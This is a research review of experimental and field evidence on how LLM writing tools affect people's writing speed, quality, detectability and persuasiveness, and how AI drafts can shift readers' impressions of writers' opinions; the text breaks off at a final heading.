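# How generative AI changes human writing and persuasion: the experimental and field evidence

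## What do these studies test, and what counts as an effect?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes or revises text on request. People write with it by asking for a full draft, pasting in their own text for revision, accepting the words it suggests as they type, or discussing a piece with it in a chat window.

The practice spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimate that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Writing was its main use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages, according to a Harvard summary of the study. About two-thirds of those writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or summarise existing text.

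Studies of writing with LLMs use randomised experiments, data from platforms that introduced writing tools, and large collections of real texts. They examine whether people write faster or better with an LLM, whether the text still carries the writer's meaning, and whether readers respond to it differently. Much of the disagreement is about whether the effects last.

How people use the tool matters, but a study that records only whether someone "used AI" groups all uses together. People can use it for automation, where the model writes the text, or for augmentation, where the person writes and the model explains, criticises or suggests. Real sessions often mix the two. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), many students first asked for a draft, then sent it back with comments for a rewrite or asked for a missing paragraph. In one experiment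 in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the 100 people with a chat tool took 3.6 conversation turns on average. AI drafts were central to their work, though they did not necessarily copy them word for word.

### From access to result

For an LLM to affect a hiring decision or a refund, someone must get access to the tool, use it and produce a different text. A reader must then respond differently to that text, and the response must change the outcome. Researchers measure different things at each step.

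| Step | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Access | Who could open the tool, from what date and at what price |
| Use | The share of people or texts involved, the number of requests, the minutes spent editing the output |
| Changed text | Writing time, graded quality, errors, faithfulness to the writer's meaning, similarity to other people's texts, tailoring (how closely an application fits the job post it answers) |
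| Reader's response | Ratings, trust, changes of attitude, guesses about who wrote the text, replies and callbacks |
| Result | A job offer, a university place, a refund; for a whole market, the total number of hires |

AI can improve a piece of writing without improving its outcome. Better grammar does not help an applicant whom the employer rejects because of their work history, and a reader who suspects that a machine wrote a letter may rate it lower. When the number of places is fixed, AI can change who gets in but not how many, even if every applicant's writing improves.

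*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than comparable applicants without them. A study that measured only essay quality would have found a benefit and missed this difference in admissions. The programme prohibited AI use but ran no detection software, so any penalty had to come from the readers. In a separate rating exercise, admissions officers could partly tell AI essays from human ones, and they gave lower scores to the essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality.

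The same study illustrates how hard it is to establish a cause. In the unadjusted data, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point (pp) lower chance of admission. Adjusting for around 400 variables describing the applicants shrank the gap to 1.5 pp. Most of the raw gap therefore probably came from differences between applicants who used AI and those who did not. Some of the remaining 1.5 pp could too, if the two groups also differed in ways that the application files do not capture.

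### Research designs

Randomised experiments remove that problem because researchers choose at random who gets the tool. With enough participants, the two groups differ only by chance in skill, motivation and everything else. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the offer of the tool caused the difference. These experiments can be unrealistic, though, because participants often write a short set piece for pay and their readers often have nothing at stake.

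An experiment with a few hundred people is also too small to show what would happen if everyone had the tool. If every job applicant had it, each would compete against better-written applications, and employers might stop trusting cover letters. Competition can also distort the experiment's results. If an applicant with the tool takes a job that an applicant without it would have won, the gap between the groups widens by both the winner's gain and the loser's loss, even though total hiring hasn't changed. Statisticians call such effects on other people spillovers.

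Platforms seldom assign a new tool at random, but they often give it to some customers and not others. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the group that got the tool with the change in the group that did not. Suppose the average score of writers with the tool rises from 50 to 58, while that of writers without it rises from 54 to 57. The estimated effect is 8 minus 3, or 5 points. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the launch. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

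Studies of a tool's rollout can measure decisions by real readers, but other changes at the same time can distort the results. The job platform Freelancer.com gave some members a cover-letter tool in April 2023, only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, so Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2026) had to assume that GPT-4's effect had settled by the launch.

In other studies, researchers can see who used a tool but cannot fairly compare users with non-users, because keen or struggling writers may take it up first. One way around this is an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts tool use and is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. A lottery for access is the cleanest example. An outage that cuts off the tool at random hours might also work, as long as it does not disrupt the writers' work in other ways. Researchers can check in the data that the instrument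 shifts use, but they have to argue that it affects the outcome only through use, because no data can confirm this. The estimate applies only to the people whose use the instrument changed.

Before-and-after studies of text collections measure how writing changed once LLMs became available. They cover more text than any experiment can, and people wrote the texts for their own purposes. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analyzes 687,241 consumer complaints, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304.3 million job posts and 15,919 United Nations press releases. By late 2024, LLM-assisted writing accounted for roughly 18% of the text in financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in UN press releases.

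These studies can show that writing changed and roughly when, but they cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of everything else that changed over the same months. They also depend on a measure that works equally well from year to year. In the four collections, growth seemed to level off in 2024. Either most people who wanted the tool already had it, or newer models wrote text that was harder to recognise. Later evidence from the web counts against a general levelling-off. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that the share with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, reaching about 24% in August 2026. The plateau in the four collections may still have been real, because complaints and press releases are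 different kinds of writing from web pages.

### Access effects and usage effects

Experiments and rollouts produce two estimates that are easy to confuse. The access effect, which many papers call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between people offered the tool and people not offered it, whether or not they used it. The usage effect is the estimated effect on people who used the tool because they were offered it.

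Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out an outcome is, so that they can compare results measured on different scales. If essay grades have an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.3 SD is 3 points. If the grades also follow a bell curve, that effect would move a writer from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and an effect of 0.5 SD would move the same writer to about the 69th. The size of an SD depends on who is in the sample, so the same 3 points would be 0.6 SD in a group whose grades vary half as much. Changes in rates, such as callback rates, can be given in percentage points (pp) or in per cent, which are different measures. A rise from 8% to 10% is an increase of 2 pp, or 25%.

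Now take an invented experiment. Researchers offer the tool to 1,000 people and withhold it from another 1,000. Of those with the offer, 60% use the tool, and nobody in the other group can. The texts of the group with the offer score 0.3 SD higher on average. If the 400 people who ignored the offer gained nothing from it, the 600 users must account for the whole difference:

usage effect = access effect ÷ increase in use = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 SD

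The division is valid only if the offer affects the outcome solely through use. Suppose the offer itself encouraged the 400 non-users, who tried harder and gained 0.1 SD. Their gain would contribute 0.04 SD to the access effect. The remaining 0.26 SD would come from the users, an average of 0.43 SD each, and part of that might also be due to encouragement.

The divisor needs care as well. People in the comparison group may find a chat program on their own. If 20% of them do, the offer has raised use by only 40 pp, and the same access effect of 0.3 SD implies a usage effect of 0.75 SD. (This version also requires that the offer put nobody off using such a tool.)

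A school deciding whether to buy licences needs the access effect, because some pupils will never open the program. Someone who intends to use the tool will care more about the usage effect, although it describes people who used the tool because they were offered it, and reluctant writers might gain more or less. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues estimate that access increased tailoring by 0.16 SD and use increased it by 1.31 SD. The ratio implies that access raised the share of letters written with the tool by only about 12 percentage points.

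### How AI detectors work and err

Experimenters usually know who had access to the AI tool, but researchers who collect texts written outside experiments mostly do not. Many of them rely on an AI detector, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is, since LLMs tend to choose likely words. Both kinds produce a score and flag the text if the score passes a threshold.

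*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines two error rates for detectors. The false positive rate is the proportion of human texts that the detector wrongly flags as AI, and the false negative rate is the proportion of AI texts that it labels as human. A higher threshold for flagging text lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so whoever sets it has to decide which error is worse.

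Early AI-text detectors could be very inaccurate. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. The best current products do far better on standard tests. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions on sale in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly everything that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the passages in which the models imitated a particular author's style.

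A detector's error rate on a test set may not hold for other texts. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to a false-alarm rate of 1% on benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no LLM writing. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

Researchers can correct for such errors if they know the rates. The share of texts that a detector flags has two parts:

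flagged share = true use × detection rate + (1 − true use) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 35% of a collection of 10,000 essays. Solving for true use gives:

true use = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.35 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40

The detector flags 3,200 of 4,000 AI essays and 300 of 6,000 human essays, for a total of 3,500.

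The Rogan–Gladen correction is a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied it to research papers. Its word-based method attributed 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022 to LLMs, and 1.9% of other papers. Because those papers predate the LLM era, Elazar and Antoniak treated the figures as false alarms and corrected their later estimates accordingly.

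The formula assumes that the error rates stay constant across the whole collection, a limitation that *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges when it uses the correction. The formula can also give an impossible negative estimate of use if the flagged share is lower than the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains.

A flag on a single text is much weaker evidence than an estimate for a collection. In the example above, humans wrote 300 of the 3,500 flagged essays, or about 9%. If the same detector were run on 10,000 essays of which only 2% came from an LLM, it would flag 160 AI essays and 490 human ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The corrected estimate for the collection would still be right: (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.02. But at such low levels, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the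 false-alarm rate. Correcting with a rate of 6% instead of 5% would lower the estimate from 2% to 0.7%, while the 40% in the first example would fall only to about 39%.

Some researchers therefore analyse whole collections of texts instead of judging each document. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) gives an LLM the same instructions that the human writers had, compares word frequencies in the human and machine texts, and calculates which mixture of the two best fits the collection. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) likewise tracks vocabulary across 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, because judgements of single documents are less stable.

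Even good detectors disagree about particular texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, and the two disagreed about 118. Detector scores are also ambiguous. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that an LLM generated an essay, the probability that the student used one at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks machine-made.

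Even a correct flag doesn't show whether a model revised the writer's own argument or wrote the whole text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM polish the prose of 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. They also flagged most of the new abstracts that the LLM wrote from the articles.

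These uncertainties have consequences for writers. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a sample to a prospective client and was told that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote.

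### Three meanings of persistence

Some studies test whether an effect persists after people lose access to the tool. Researchers let one group practise with an LLM, then test everyone without it. The group that used the LLM may do better because they learned from its drafts, or worse because they skipped practice that would have taught them more.

Whether an effect lasts as readers adapt depends on what they learn. A well-tailored letter used to take an applicant effort, so an employer could read it as a signal, something that takes effort or is hard to fake and so lets a reader infer a hidden quality. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, employers may stop rewarding it. An experiment in which unsuspecting readers judge a few letters cannot detect this change, so researchers need to follow real decisions for months after a tool arrives.

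Persistence is how long a text's effect on its reader lasts. Someone whose view of a policy moves 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale after a chat with an LLM may have drifted back a month later. Researchers test this by surveying the same people again, and they must check whether those who answer the second survey differ from those who drop out.

An effect can persist in one of these senses but not another. A writing tool might improve applicants' letters for as long as they have it, but lead to no extra callbacks once employers realize applicants are using it, and leave applicants no better at writing once they lose access.

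### Why the model version matters

Each study in this field measures the effects of particular models, and many published results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models may write better, follow instructions more closely or produce text that is harder to detect as AI-written, so their effects may differ.

This delay is common across LLM research. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate LLMs. Of those from 2026 whose newest model had a known successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Among journal articles that appeared after a successor's release and had usable records, 80.6% were already behind when the journal received them. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that randomised trials tested models 4.6 quarters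 older than those in the reference group of studies. In that field, at least, the studies best suited to showing cause and effect tend to test older models.

A recent paper may have tested an old model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 hand-picked records, includes three papers posted on 15 July 2026 whose newest models were roughly 455 to 722 days old. Only 7 of the 40 records identified the model precisely, and a label such as "ChatGPT" has covered many models over the years. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they audited state when the test took place, and they estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. These audits cover many kinds of evaluation, but writing experiments also take time to run and publish.

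Findings that an early model failed to help weaken most with age, because a better model may succeed at the same task. How readers treat a text they believe is machine-written probably depends less on the model than on what they have come to expect, so the year of the study matters as much as the model version.

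## Do people write faster and better with a model?

Research on this question largely starts from *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). For an experiment in early 2023, the two MIT economists recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each wrote two short workplace documents, such as a press release, a brief report or a delicate email. Between the two tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second document. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so both groups had the same interruption. Participants received $10, plus up to $14 more for better grades.

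Writers who were not offered ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes on the second document. Those who were offered it took 11 minutes (40%) less, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations (18%) higher. These differences measure the effect of being offered ChatGPT. About 80% of the people offered it used it, as did 10% to 20% of the comparison group, so the offer raised use by 60 to 70 percentage points. This implies that using ChatGPT raised grades by roughly 0.64 to 0.75 standard deviations.

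Most of the time saved came from letting ChatGPT do the writing. A third of the group with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. People who edited for longer did not get higher grades, and the documents people produced with ChatGPT scored no better than its raw output. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about using ChatGPT to automate writing.

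ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between writers. In the comparison group, people who did well on the first document tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. Writers with low first grades gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high first grades kept the same grades, and both groups saved about ten minutes.

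Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the people who had been offered ChatGPT reported using it in their jobs during the past week, compared with 18% of those who had not. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. About a third of the non-users said ChatGPT was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. The documents in the experiment required no such information and little factual precision. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in ordinary work.

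### A newer model and a harder task

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used a task that required more analysis. The researchers gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from a fictional boss about a business problem and a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. A random half could consult a GPT-4.1-based assistant that already had the report.

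Cruces and colleagues compared people who had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree with people who had completed less than half or none. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD in the less educated group and by 0.83 SD in the more educated one. This reduced the more educated group's lead from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD, closing about three-quarters of the gap. Less educated people with the assistant scored well above more educated people without it.

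The time savings were far smaller than in 2023. The assistant saved less educated participants about 1 minute from an average of 10.7, and more educated ones 1.5 minutes from an average of 10.4. Participants probably spent much of that time reading the email and the report, which left less typing to save. They weren't insisting on writing for themselves, since 64% of those who used the assistant pasted its whole text into their answer.

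### Smaller gains, and some null results

Creative writing improved less. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly economics students at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things with their thoughts. Access to ChatGPT raised creativity ratings by 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, or about 0.23 SD, after adjusting for text length. Texts written with access were longer, so this adjustment may remove part of the tool's effect. The unadjusted difference is about 0.4 points.

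People who had access to the chatbot but sent it no messages scored no better than people without access. Atzori and colleagues conclude that active use produced the whole gain. That is plausible, but participants chose whether to use the chatbot, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Ratings rose with the number of messages up to about eight and then fell, but participants also chose how many to send.

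*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study at the University of Minnesota, found no detectable gain in quality from using a chatbot. It randomly assigned 24 students to write a short essay with no chatbot, with at most three requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, or with unlimited requests. Average grades were 88.7%, 88.4% and 89.4%, respectively. Students with more access took longer, with times rising from 22.5 minutes without the chatbot to 27.8 with limited access and 30.4 with unlimited access.

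With eight students in each group, this result is weak evidence about whether the tool improves essays. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 SD, more than three times the effect that Noy and Zhang found. The grades were also close to the top of the scale, and the totals are uncertain because the paper's averages for the seven graded items imply totals of about 91% and 92% for the two chatbot groups.

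The longer writing times are easier to explain, because the students received a flat $10 gift card for a session of about half an hour and gained little by finishing early. Noy and Zhang's participants were paid by the task online, so they earned more per hour if they worked fast. The chatbot in the pilot also did not retain earlier messages, which confused some students. Even so, the pilot suggests that people can use a model to do more work on a text instead of finishing it sooner.

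*Accepted with Minor Revisions* tests whether an AI draft is as good a starting point as a human one. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with a computer science background edit abstracts of published papers. Some received the original abstract and others a version by GPT-4o, and only some in each group were told which they had. Three reviewers, who did not know the source, then compared each edited abstract with the published one. When the editors did not know the source either, reviewers accepted 71% of the abstracts that began as AI drafts and 73% of those that began as human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The editors changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI drafts.

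The acceptance rule makes this apparently strong result for the model harder to interpret. Reviewers scored each abstract from 0 to 100, where 50 meant it was as good as the published version, and only scores above 50 counted as acceptance. An editor who started from the published abstract therefore had to improve it to be accepted, even if it was already good. Reviewers still accepted nearly three-quarters of these edited originals, which suggests that they were generous. No one wrote an abstract from scratch, so Hazra and colleagues cannot show whether the tool beats unaided writing.

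### How much text the model suggests

Most of these experiments gave people a chatbot that could write a whole draft. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) varied how much text the model offered at a time. Each of the 131 participants wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Pressing Tab showed up to five suggestions from GPT-3.

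Dhillon and colleagues found that sentence suggestions lowered quality by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and did not make people write faster. Paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.18 points and writing speed by roughly a fifth. They suggest that judging isolated sentences one after another interrupts a writer's train of thought, while a paragraph gives the writer a structure to work with.

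The suggestions also made the essays feel less like the participants' own. Ratings of ownership on a 20-point scale fell by 3.7 points with sentence suggestions and 5.7 with paragraph suggestions. Satisfaction fell by about two points in both cases. Similarly, in the Minnesota pilot, five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access.

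Practice with the tool could account for some of the advantage of paragraph suggestions over sentence suggestions. People wrote the essay with paragraph suggestions either first or immediately after the one with sentence suggestions. GPT-3 was also already an old model when the study ran in 2023, and a better one might suggest sentences that help.

### What the graders measured

"Quality" meant something different in each study.

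| Study | Who graded | Did graders know who had AI help? | What they scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Three professionals from the writer's occupation | No | Overall grade, 1 to 7 | +0.45 SD with access |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-5-mini; two students regraded a tenth of the replies | The students did not | Content (two-thirds) and writing (one-third), 0 to 10 | +1.24 SD and +0.83 SD with access |
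| Atzori and colleagues | Four online raters | No | Creativity, 1 to 10 | About +0.23 SD with access |
| Christenson and colleagues | Two writing-centre consultants | Not stated in the main text | Seven items, five-point scales | No detectable difference |
| Hazra and colleagues | Three reviewers, mostly graduate students | No | Better than the published abstract or not | Similar acceptance for AI and human drafts |
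| Dhillon and colleagues | Two raters | Not stated in the main text | Relevance, concision and argument, 1 to 7 | −0.29 points (sentences), +0.18 points (paragraphs) |

Blind grading does not explain why some gains are larger than others. Noy and Zhang's study and the Venetian experiment both used blind graders, but the effect was about twice as large in the first.

The scoring criteria probably matter more. In the Argentine experiment, two-thirds of the score depended on diagnosing the business problem and proposing a solution. The AI assistant had the report and could do much of that analysis, so the 1.24 SD gain is only partly a gain in writing, although the writing scores rose too. Clear, conventional prose, which these models write well, does not raise a creativity rating.

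Another doubt is that GPT-5-mini, which graded the replies, might give higher scores to text that another model wrote. Cruces and colleagues also had models from two other companies grade the replies, and two economics students graded a random tenth by hand without knowing who had used the assistant. The scores agreed closely. Some bias could remain, but it is unlikely to account for an effect this large.

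Disagreement among graders also increases the SD, so the same improvement looks smaller when measured in SDs. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the correlation between two graders' marks for the same document was only 0.44. If people disagree even more about creativity than about a press release, noisier grading explains part of the gap between those two experiments.

### Do weaker writers gain most?

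Several of these studies support the claim that weaker writers gain more from a model, though they define weakness differently. Noy and Zhang measured it by the grade on an earlier document, and Cruces and colleagues by education. In Dhillon and colleagues' study, paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.53 points among people who did not write regularly and by 0.07 among those who did. The estimate for professional writers was negative, but there were only about seven of them. In the Venice study, a test of divergent thinking predicted ratings for people who wrote alone but not for those with access to ChatGPT.

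If most people hand in the model's text with few changes, their grades end up close to the model's, whatever their skill. Someone who would have written a poor document gets a much better grade, while someone who would have matched the model only saves time. This may explain much of what Noy and Zhang saw. The tool evened out the documents, but it did not necessarily make weaker writers better at writing.

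In the Argentine experiment, more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were 10 percentage points less likely to paste in its answer whole. Their work with the assistant was still slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. They also saved slightly more time, so the assistant narrowed the gap in quality but not in speed.

The tendency for weaker writers to gain most is less reliable when people must judge a model's advice and act on it. Cruces and colleagues review evidence on both sides. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, quality rose by about 43% for the weaker performers and 17% for the stronger. But when researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the stronger ones did better and the weaker ones did worse. The more able participants also gained more in a university debating competition. The claim holds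 up well for short documents that a model can write almost unaided, but it does not extend to every task that involves words.

### Do the time savings appear at work?

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest workplace experiment among these studies. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, tracked time spent in the programs for six months but could not see the text, so they could not measure its quality.

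Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, or 11%, and they still replied to about as many conversations. Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. This estimate is too high if lighter users also saved time. Some of the time saved may have been spent on reading rather than writing, because Copilot summarises long exchanges and flags messages that need a reply.

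Workers did not spend less time in Word or complete significantly more documents. Among regular Copilot users, the margin of error allows a saving of at most about ten minutes a week, roughly a tenth of their time in Word and well below the 40% saving that Noy and Zhang found. However, "regular users" includes people who used Copilot mainly in meetings or email, and Word was the least used of the three.

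Dillon and colleagues also measured how long documents took from creation to completion. The average was about 187 hours, or nearly eight days, most of which must have been waiting or other work, so saving 11 minutes of drafting would make no noticeable difference. The overall change was too small to distinguish from zero, although workers with access finished documents with several contributors about 42 hours sooner, from an average of 12 days. Copilot may have helped there by keeping people up to date with colleagues' edits. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, found that users spent half an hour less a week reading email and completed documents 12% faster.

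The time savings seen in laboratory experiments partly carry over to email, but there is little sign of them in documents. People in an experiment are given a self-contained task that suits the tool, while workers have to find such tasks among everything else they do. Copilot was also new, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access. Workers with better models and more practice may save more time, but these data end in 2024.

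## Does the finished text still say what the writer meant?

To find out whether an AI version of a text keeps the writer's meaning, researchers must compare it with other evidence of what the writer believes, such as the writer's own text or answers to direct questions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected both from 1,501 British adults in the main study of five.

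Each participant received three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three chatbots (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the finished text. Participants had to edit the chatbot's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their view to someone.

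Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. They preferred it to their own version in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. Convenience is an unlikely reason, because they had already written their own version. In just over half of the cases where they chose the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

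### How readers saw the writers

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities of the text and its writer, without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison left out AI versions that the writers had rejected in favour of their own. Ratings of all 29 qualities differed between the writers' own paragraphs and the AI versions.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI (points on a 0 to 100 scale) |
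|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Writers also seemed more privileged when they used AI. The odds that a reader put the writer in a higher education category were 5.3 times as high, and 4.4 times as high for a higher income category.

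Readers' impressions of the writers changed more when the writers supplied less. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the chatbot had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. It fell to 6.0 when the chatbot had to "improve" the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it. Impressions changed most for writers whose own paragraphs were weak. Writers whose own text sounded unconfident gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3, so the writers came to seem more alike.

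Writers rated how acceptable these changes would be on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 81 to seeming clearer and 73 to seeming more informative, but only 35 to seeming more extreme. Yet they kept choosing paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

### Warnings, instructions and a filter

Perhaps the writers hadn't noticed the changes. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing which text they preferred. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned changes that writers tend to like, changes they tend to dislike, or both. None of the warnings reliably altered how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The warnings also described what AI tends to do in general, and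 writers might react differently if they learned that readers had misjudged their own paragraph.

The next study, with 769 writers, tried to change the text instead. All the chatbots worked from bullet points, and without any intervention they made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, the figure was 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

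Filtering AI drafts worked better. The researchers trained two models on the readers' ratings from the main study. One used the bullet points to predict how readers would perceive the writer's own paragraph, and the other predicted how they would perceive each of several AI drafts. The filter then picked the draft whose predicted position was closest to the writer's, penalizing drafts that seemed too extreme more than those that seemed too moderate. This more than halved the effect, to 3.4 points.

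The filter also made the AI text less popular with writers, who preferred the filtered version to their own in 49% of cases, compared with 59% for the unfiltered one. Writers liked the gains in clarity and confidence, and the filter removed about a quarter of them. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so a filter that targets one of these impressions also weakens the others. Developers who want people to use their product therefore have little commercial reason to add such a filter.

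### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether the changed impressions affect readers' behavior and opinions. In the first, 802 readers played a trust game. They had 20p for each paragraph and could send any part of it to the author, who would receive three times the amount sent and could return some. Readers sent 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the second, 7,996 readers gave their view of a proposition before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their views 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones.

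Both effects were larger where the AI version had changed readers' impressions most. In those pairs, AI raised trust by 2.49p and persuasion by 2.87 points. Where it had changed impressions least, it raised trust by only 0.58p and had no detectable effect on persuasion. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI's distortion. But they selected these pairs from existing paragraphs and did not vary the distortion at random. AI changes impressions most when the writer's own paragraph is weak, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many weak human paragraphs, which the AI versions would easily beat. Readers also gave their second answer straight after reading, so the result does not show how long the change lasts.

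### Essays that took no side

An American experiment from the same year seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its 100 participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with a chatbot and some without. Some of those with the chatbot asked it for information or advice and wrote the essay themselves, while others relied on it heavily for the text. Neutral essays were 69% more common among the heavy users than among people without the chatbot.

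Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without the chatbot. Essays by people who had only consulted the chatbot resembled those written without it.

The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money may be more likely both to let the chatbot write the essay and to accept a neutral one. Comparing heavy users with the control group therefore doesn't isolate the effect of heavy use, and the comparison covers only about 71 people. The researchers infer that the neutral essays failed to convey what participants thought. However, their opening questionnaire asked about AI and writing habits, not money, so there is no record of participants' opinions to compare with the essays.

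### How much does a request to edit change?

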